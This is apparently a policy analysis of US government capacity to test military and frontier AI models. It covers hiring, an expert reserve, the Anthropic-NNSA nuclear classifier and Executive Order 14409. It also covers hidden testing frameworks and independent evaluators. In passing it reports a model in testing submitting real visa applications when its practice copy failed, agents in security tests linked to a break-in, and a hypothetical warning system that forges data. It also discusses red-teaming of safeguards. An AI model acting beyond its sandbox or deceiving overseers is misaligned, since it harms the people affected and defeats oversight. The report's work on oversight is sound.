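An analysis by the advocacy group ARI earlier in 2026 found that the Pentagon had missed the importance of hiring AI talent in its plans for AI (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). At the end of June, the Pentagon and OPM launched "War Force", the Pentagon's branch of the Tech Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). It aims to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data systems (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*).

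Engineers like these could build the software layer that lets the army swap one model for another. Fewer of them will know how to look for a hidden aim in a model's weights, so the two programmes only partly meet the need for AI safety specialists.

In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who used to run research at OpenAI. The Army said they would not work on projects involving their employers. But Palantir was already a major military supplier, and OpenAI won its Pentagon contract the same summer, so the appointments were bound to raise questions about influence.

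The officers were to serve about 120 hours a year. That is enough time to advise generals on what to buy or whom to recruit, but not to do much testing. Checking 3,000 of the convoy assistant's routes requires 750 hours, which would take all four officers more than a year and a half.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the new director of CAISI, then replaced him almost immediately with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the formalities of joining, but Transformer says he was four days into the job when the White House stepped in, partly out of hostility to Anthropic.

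Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Fall left CAISI after three months as director. Federal hiring usually takes three to six months, so a researcher who applied to CAISI on Fall's first day would probably have started after he left.

Burns's case may put off the people agencies want to hire. Officials seem to have objected to where Burns had worked, which is a different problem from the usual worry that recruits will favour their former employer. Researchers thinking of leaving a firm now have to consider whether it might quarrel with the White House, as well as the pay and shares they would lose.

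### The expert reserve

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered the creation of a reserve of outside experts called the AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "initiate efforts" to establish it. That wording required OPM only to start work, so holding a meeting could be enough to meet the deadline. OPM does not appear to have announced a reserve by early December, although it may be making plans privately.

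OPM has to do this with far fewer people while also running the Tech Force. By July it had cut its workforce by a third and was looking for further cuts (Heckman, 2026). Small Wars Journal calls the reserve concept "novel and untested" and expects clearance times to be a practical problem.

The Institute for Law & AI had already drawn up a fairly detailed design for such a reserve. A permanent office would choose specialists by skill, get them security clearances in advance and make them special government employees. Reservists would have job protection like that of military reservists and would train with federal agencies perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside the big AI conferences many of them already attend. Former officials told the institute that joint training is essential, because civilians from different organisations may not know who is in charge.

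Where the government houses the reserve could affect who joins. The institute considered the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST. Homeland Security has the most relevant experience of emergencies, but several researchers at frontier firms said they would be less willing to work for it because it is bureaucratic and they object to some of what it does. NSPM-11 tells OPM to set up the reserve in coordination with Homeland Security. If Homeland Security runs it, some of the most useful people may not join.

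Mahmood proposes that Congress authorise $100 million for a similar reserve at the Pentagon, to cover pay and clearances. A day's work at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale costs about $750, so the money would cover clearances and pay for almost 1,000 reservists even if each served the full 130 days. A useful reserve could be much smaller. One hundred reservists serving ten days a year would cost about $750,000 a year in pay and $500,000 at the start for clearances, plus the cost of the office and the exercises.

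### Which jobs need permanent staff

Those 100 reservists would together do about as much work in a year as four or five full-time employees. The benefit of a reserve is its wide range of up-to-date skills, so an agency should save reservists for rare or unfamiliar problems.

Most of the work on the convoy assistant is ongoing, and an agency needs permanent staff for it, partly because they will remember what went wrong last time. Someone has to maintain the test routes and the records of old versions, watch for new kinds of error, and test each replacement model. If the Pentagon keeps to Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days of release, staff will have to test replacements several times a year, on dates the developers choose.

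A defence agency also needs its own experts for decisions that bind the government. An official has to choose between suppliers, judge whether a contractor's advice is sound, and accept the remaining risk before an AI assistant plans real convoys. A borrowed expert can inform these decisions but should not make them while another employer pays their salary.

Reservists are better suited to designing tests for a new kind of model, attacking a system once or twice a year to look for weaknesses, and tracing a fault that the permanent staff could not. In the Institute for Law & AI's scenario of a warning system that forges satellite data, the Pentagon would want people who had seen similar behaviour in other recent models. Few agencies could justify employing such people year-round.

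The hardest case is a serious fault in a model from a leading developer. The people who trained the model are probably best able to find the cause, but they also have the most to lose if it is embarrassing. Calling them up as neutral reservists would hide that conflict of interest. It would be better for them to come openly as the supplier's representatives, under a contract that obliges the supplier to help, while permanent staff and reservists who don't work for the supplier check what they say.

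Permanent staff will gradually lose touch with the newest methods. Exchange assignments can help with this too, because they can also send staff out to learn. An army tester could spend six months at a university or a non-profit evaluator and then return to work on the convoy assistant.

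## Partnerships and joint testing

A firm and an agency can also work on a model together without anyone changing employer. The developer gives government testers access to the model, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, and lends engineers who can explain what the testers find. The agency contributes what it knows about weapons and foreign intelligence services, and can help the firm protect itself. But the agency cannot share secrets with people who lack clearances, and the developer does not want to hand over its customers' conversations.

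### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, worked within those limits to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. It looks for conversations that might help someone make a nuclear weapon and ignores those about nuclear power, medicine or policy. This is difficult because a physics student and a bomb-maker may ask similar questions, and the people who best know which details matter are not free to explain why.

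Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two sides went about it:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year.
2. They drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about weapons development, and kept it at a level of classification that let them share it with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, some worrying and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Because Anthropic invented the prompts, it did not have to reveal anything its users had written.
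5. The NNSA checked the classifier's verdicts, Anthropic refined it, and they repeated the cycle.

The classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and none of the harmless ones. Overall, it classified 96.2 per cent of prompts correctly.

Those figures also imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were worrying, because every mistake was a missed worrying prompt, so 3.8 per cent of all the prompts must equal 5.2 per cent of the worrying ones. If there were 300 prompts in total, the classifier missed about 11 of 219 worrying prompts and correctly passed all 81 harmless ones. By the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent, given no false alarms in 81 harmless prompts.

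That uncertainty matters because in real use nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the conversations the classifier screens is worrying. In a million conversations it would catch about 95 of the 100 worrying ones, but the reviewers' workload would depend almost entirely on the false alarms:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are really worrying |
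|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 1 in 390 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

Anthropic ran into false alarms when it used the classifier on a portion of Claude's conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises many flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic did not publish a detection rate for real conversations, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many worrying conversations the classifier missed.

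In this case, the state supplied most of the expertise to the firm. Anthropic already knew how to build a classifier and needed the NNSA to tell it what the classifier should look for. A defence agency could use the same method to get help from a firm. For example, army engineers could invent maps containing the symbols that the convoy assistant misreads, and the developer could train the model on them without seeing a real route. The army would then need to test the result on secret maps, because invented examples tend to be tidier than real ones.

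Government testers have also attacked Anthropic's more general safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the testers found a range of weaknesses before and after deployment, and that the company's engineers used these findings to strengthen the safeguards.

### Help with the firms' security

The White House wants the government to protect AI firms as well as test their models. In NSPM-11 it gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. According to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the partners would share threat intelligence, red-team systems together, do joint research, and improve the firms' physical and cyber security. The government would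 also help firms vet their staff. The NSA is to work through its AI Security Center, and Small Wars Journal notes that the partnerships cover data-centre security.

The models' weights are the most valuable thing in those data centres. A foreign intelligence service that stole them would have the newest model at once, instead of waiting several months for an open-weight one of similar strength, and could train the safeguards out of it. An AI firm would struggle to defend itself on its own against a hostile state, so American taxpayers have a good reason to help even a very rich company.

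Vetting could be the most awkward part of a partnership. Many of the researchers who train frontier models were born abroad, and a firm that let the government screen them might lose some of the people whose expertise the agencies want. The NSA would also be in an odd position if it had to give an unwelcome verdict on a model after protecting its weights and red-teaming it alongside the developer's staff.

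NSPM-11 also calls for standard test methods. If the Army and the Navy tested a model the same way, each could use the other's results. But their tests would miss the same faults, and each service would still have to decide how rare a dangerous error must be for its own work.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Three days before NSPM-11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals with models that are unusually good at cyber attack. As the Federal Register printed it, the testing scheme works like this:

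1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks, develop classified benchmarks to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had 60 days, until 1 August.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model that it is still developing is above the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, in consultation with CISA's director, White House advisers and others.
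4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government has to accept rules on confidentiality, security, insider threats and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

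The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release.

A month is enough time to run a test but probably too short to develop one, since AISI worked on its simulated network for five months. The government therefore has to keep benchmarks ready that are too hard for the newest model.

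The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. Developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details of many models in government systems would also attract spies. The order came with no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for 2027 to run the clearinghouse it is supposed to set up to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

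The benchmarks cover only cyber skills, so the army would still need its own contract for access to the convoy assistant's underlying model to find out how well the model reads maps.

### How the scheme has worked

The government already had some access to companies' models before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let NIST, CAISI's parent agency, test their major models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Meta had not signed by 24 June, when the White House was urging it to join (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026).

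By then the government was restricting access to models as well as testing them. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cyber model (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)). OpenAI got the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July.

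White House officials went through the new voluntary framework with leading developers on 4 August but did not publish it. Most of what the public knows comes from people who described it to reporters, chiefly for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*:

- It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition.
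- It leaves out open models.
- Officials encouraged firms to submit models that are nearly ready for release.
- Submitted models stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Testing a nearly finished model lets the government examine what customers will get, but it may come too late to prevent accidents inside the firm. OpenAI's researchers traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to early May, when agents were working on security tests of an unreleased OpenAI model. A review just before launch would not have stopped it. Nolan thinks the limits on employees' access may be meant to restrict a developer's own use of its model during the 30 days. If so, those limits might also keep away the engineers whom the testers need most.

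Leaving out open models is a smaller loss for the government than it might seem, because anyone can test a model whose weights are public. But the government loses the chance to test these models before release, and it cannot recall a dangerous one once people have downloaded it. The Pentagon has begun using open models itself, so it will have to test them after release.

The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it. Neither the government nor the developers appear to have published an account of any review under the framework. The public therefore cannot tell how many models the government has reviewed since August, how long the reviews took,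 or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

There is more evidence about what happens when testing goes wrong. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's real website. The model was supposed to practise on a copy of the form, but the copy failed to load. In response, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, told all developers that they must report and fix such incidents, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force did not specify any penalties (Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

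According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force then put Emil Michael in charge of designing the reporting process. Michael also oversees the Pentagon's AI office and negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. A firm that reports an accident may therefore be telling an important customer about it. The Pentagon needs to hear about such accidents, but firms would probably report more of them, and sooner, to an office with no part in awarding contracts.

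Critics doubt that any of this is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls on Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. The centre is a liberal think tank and a frequent opponent of the administration, but Adam Thierer of R Street, which favours free markets, also speaks of "de facto licensing". The centre grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to a president exercising such power in secret, without authority from Congress or clear ways to challenge a decision.

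This kind of pressure probably brings more developers into the scheme, but it is less likely to make them candid. A developer that fears losing the right to sell its model has a reason to answer the testers' questions correctly and volunteer nothing else.

### CAISI stops publishing

In June the White House reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, protested in a letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. He welcomed the NSA's role in testing but argued that outside researchers and developers benefit from CAISI's findings. CAISI had warned businesses about security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Budd asked the two officials to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

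Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August, and an Associated Press report carried by ABC News said CAISI had still not resumed by November. CAISI still does some public work, such as its partnership with Scale AI on the chemistry benchmark. But a benchmark provides only the questions, and buyers also need to know how particular models performed.

The White House has meanwhile tightened its control over CAISI's staff. In about April, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a story in The Information. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that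 staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Direct access to the White House could give CAISI more influence, but it also makes interference easier. Critics worry that officials could soften a finding to please the industry. Officials could also exaggerate one to hurt a company they dislike, and this administration has a long-running quarrel with Anthropic. When CAISI published its evaluations, outside researchers could look for signs of either. Now they may not hear about the results, and they have to take any they do hear about on trust.

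The Pentagon can presumably still see CAISI's work in private. The Pentagon's smaller contractors, its allies and universities lose more. CAISI may suffer too, because researchers often want to publish and outsiders can no longer point out mistakes in its tests.

### The reasons for secrecy

The administration has explained little of this in public. When reporters asked about the framework, a White House official said the government does not have to "broadcast" something just because it is unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

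There are still good security reasons to keep some of the work secret. The NSA's benchmarks may draw on what it knows about breaking into other countries' networks, which it would not want those countries to learn. Developers who knew the questions could train their models on them, deliberately or not, and the scores would then mean less. A report that a model can carry out a particular attack might also help criminals choose a model.

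These reasons for secrecy apply to the questions and detailed findings, but much less to the framework's rules, such as how long a review lasts and how a company becomes a trusted partner. AISI's report on its Zero Energy network shows that a state can also publish useful results without revealing the test. It included each model's success rate, time and cost, and nobody could repeat the attack from those numbers.

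Whether to publish evaluations of Chinese models is harder to decide. The weights are public, so attackers can look for weaknesses themselves, and publishing CAISI's findings warns American users. But publication also helps Chinese developers fix those weaknesses, which an intelligence agency might prefer to keep secret.

### Who judges the judge?

The NSA heavily influences what the benchmarks measure and which models exceed the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the scheme because no outside party with the necessary expertise can catch the agency's errors. If the benchmarks omitted attacks on power station control systems, a model that was good at those attacks and mediocre at others would stay below the threshold, and repeating the same benchmarks would never reveal the omission.

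The Treasury and CISA help the NSA develop the benchmarks, but the NSA's director has the final say. The agency also has other interests in the outcome, because it belongs to the Pentagon, which buys these models, and it reportedly uses Mythos itself.

The same body often sets and applies a standard. The Associated Press points out that the federal road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the results and also sets the safety standards. Drivers and manufacturers can see the results and dispute them. Critics of the NSA have a stronger case because it does both jobs in secret.

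Several other bodies could do some of the judging:

| Assessor | What it is best placed to see | Whom it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA | Classified benchmarks and the models that firms submit | The Pentagon, to which it belongs |
| Federally funded research centres | Classified benchmarks and threats, if agencies share them | The agencies that fund them |
| Evaluators embedded in firms | Unreleased models and the firm's internal work | The firm, which grants the access |
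| The Pentagon's own testers | The whole system in military use | The Pentagon's leaders, who want it quickly |

#### Federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon name several research centres as third-party assessors. Candidates include centres at MITRE, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when independent assessors examine a cloud service for federal use. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

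The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review. The centres may also be short of AI specialists. Their independence is limited too, because most of their income comes from the government. A centre could well tell the NSA that a benchmark contains a technical mistake, but it might find it harder to tell the Pentagon that a model senior officials badly want is not ready. Sending its reports to the relevant committees of Congress, classified where necessary, would make such a warning harder to suppress.

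#### Evaluators inside the firms

Two developers have recently let outsiders work inside their companies. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that Anthropic had given six people from METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture among the evaluators Anthropic has embedded.

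OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

A delay could matter a great deal to the Pentagon because of its 30-day target for fielding new models. If an assessor found a serious fault and published it six weeks after launch, soldiers might already be using the model. The Pentagon could require in its contracts that it receive every such report immediately and unredacted. A developer would have little reason to refuse on grounds of confidentiality, because the Pentagon can sign a non-disclosure agreement and already handles far more sensitive documents.

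Embedded evaluators can also check promises that customers cannot verify. At the end of November, Amodei said Anthropic was delaying a new model by six weeks to improve its safeguards and had limited its own employees' use of it. He also said the company would experiment with waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train their successors. Embedded evaluators can find out whether staff followed these restrictions.

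Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners work for the government and have legal authority, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. A firm could restrict or end this access, most likely when relations were poor and the access mattered most. An evaluator at a developer's office also does not see how the model behaves on a classified network.

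#### The Pentagon's existing test plans

Apollo Research has proposed using the Pentagon's existing test plans, which would avoid the need for a new system of assessment. In a test plan, the people running a programme set out before the trials what they will measure, under what conditions and by what standard, which makes a bad result harder to excuse later. Each plan also concerns a particular mission, so it suits questions that the NSA's cyber benchmarks cannot cover.

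For the convoy assistant, the army could specify in the plan how many routes the model must complete without a dangerous error and when to repeat the tests. Embedded evaluators could tell the testers which faults they had seen in earlier versions.

The proposal would still need enough testers, despite the cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office, and officials who follow the plan. Unless Congress put the plan's requirements into law, Hegseth's waiver board could waive them, and the convoy crews would lose that protection.
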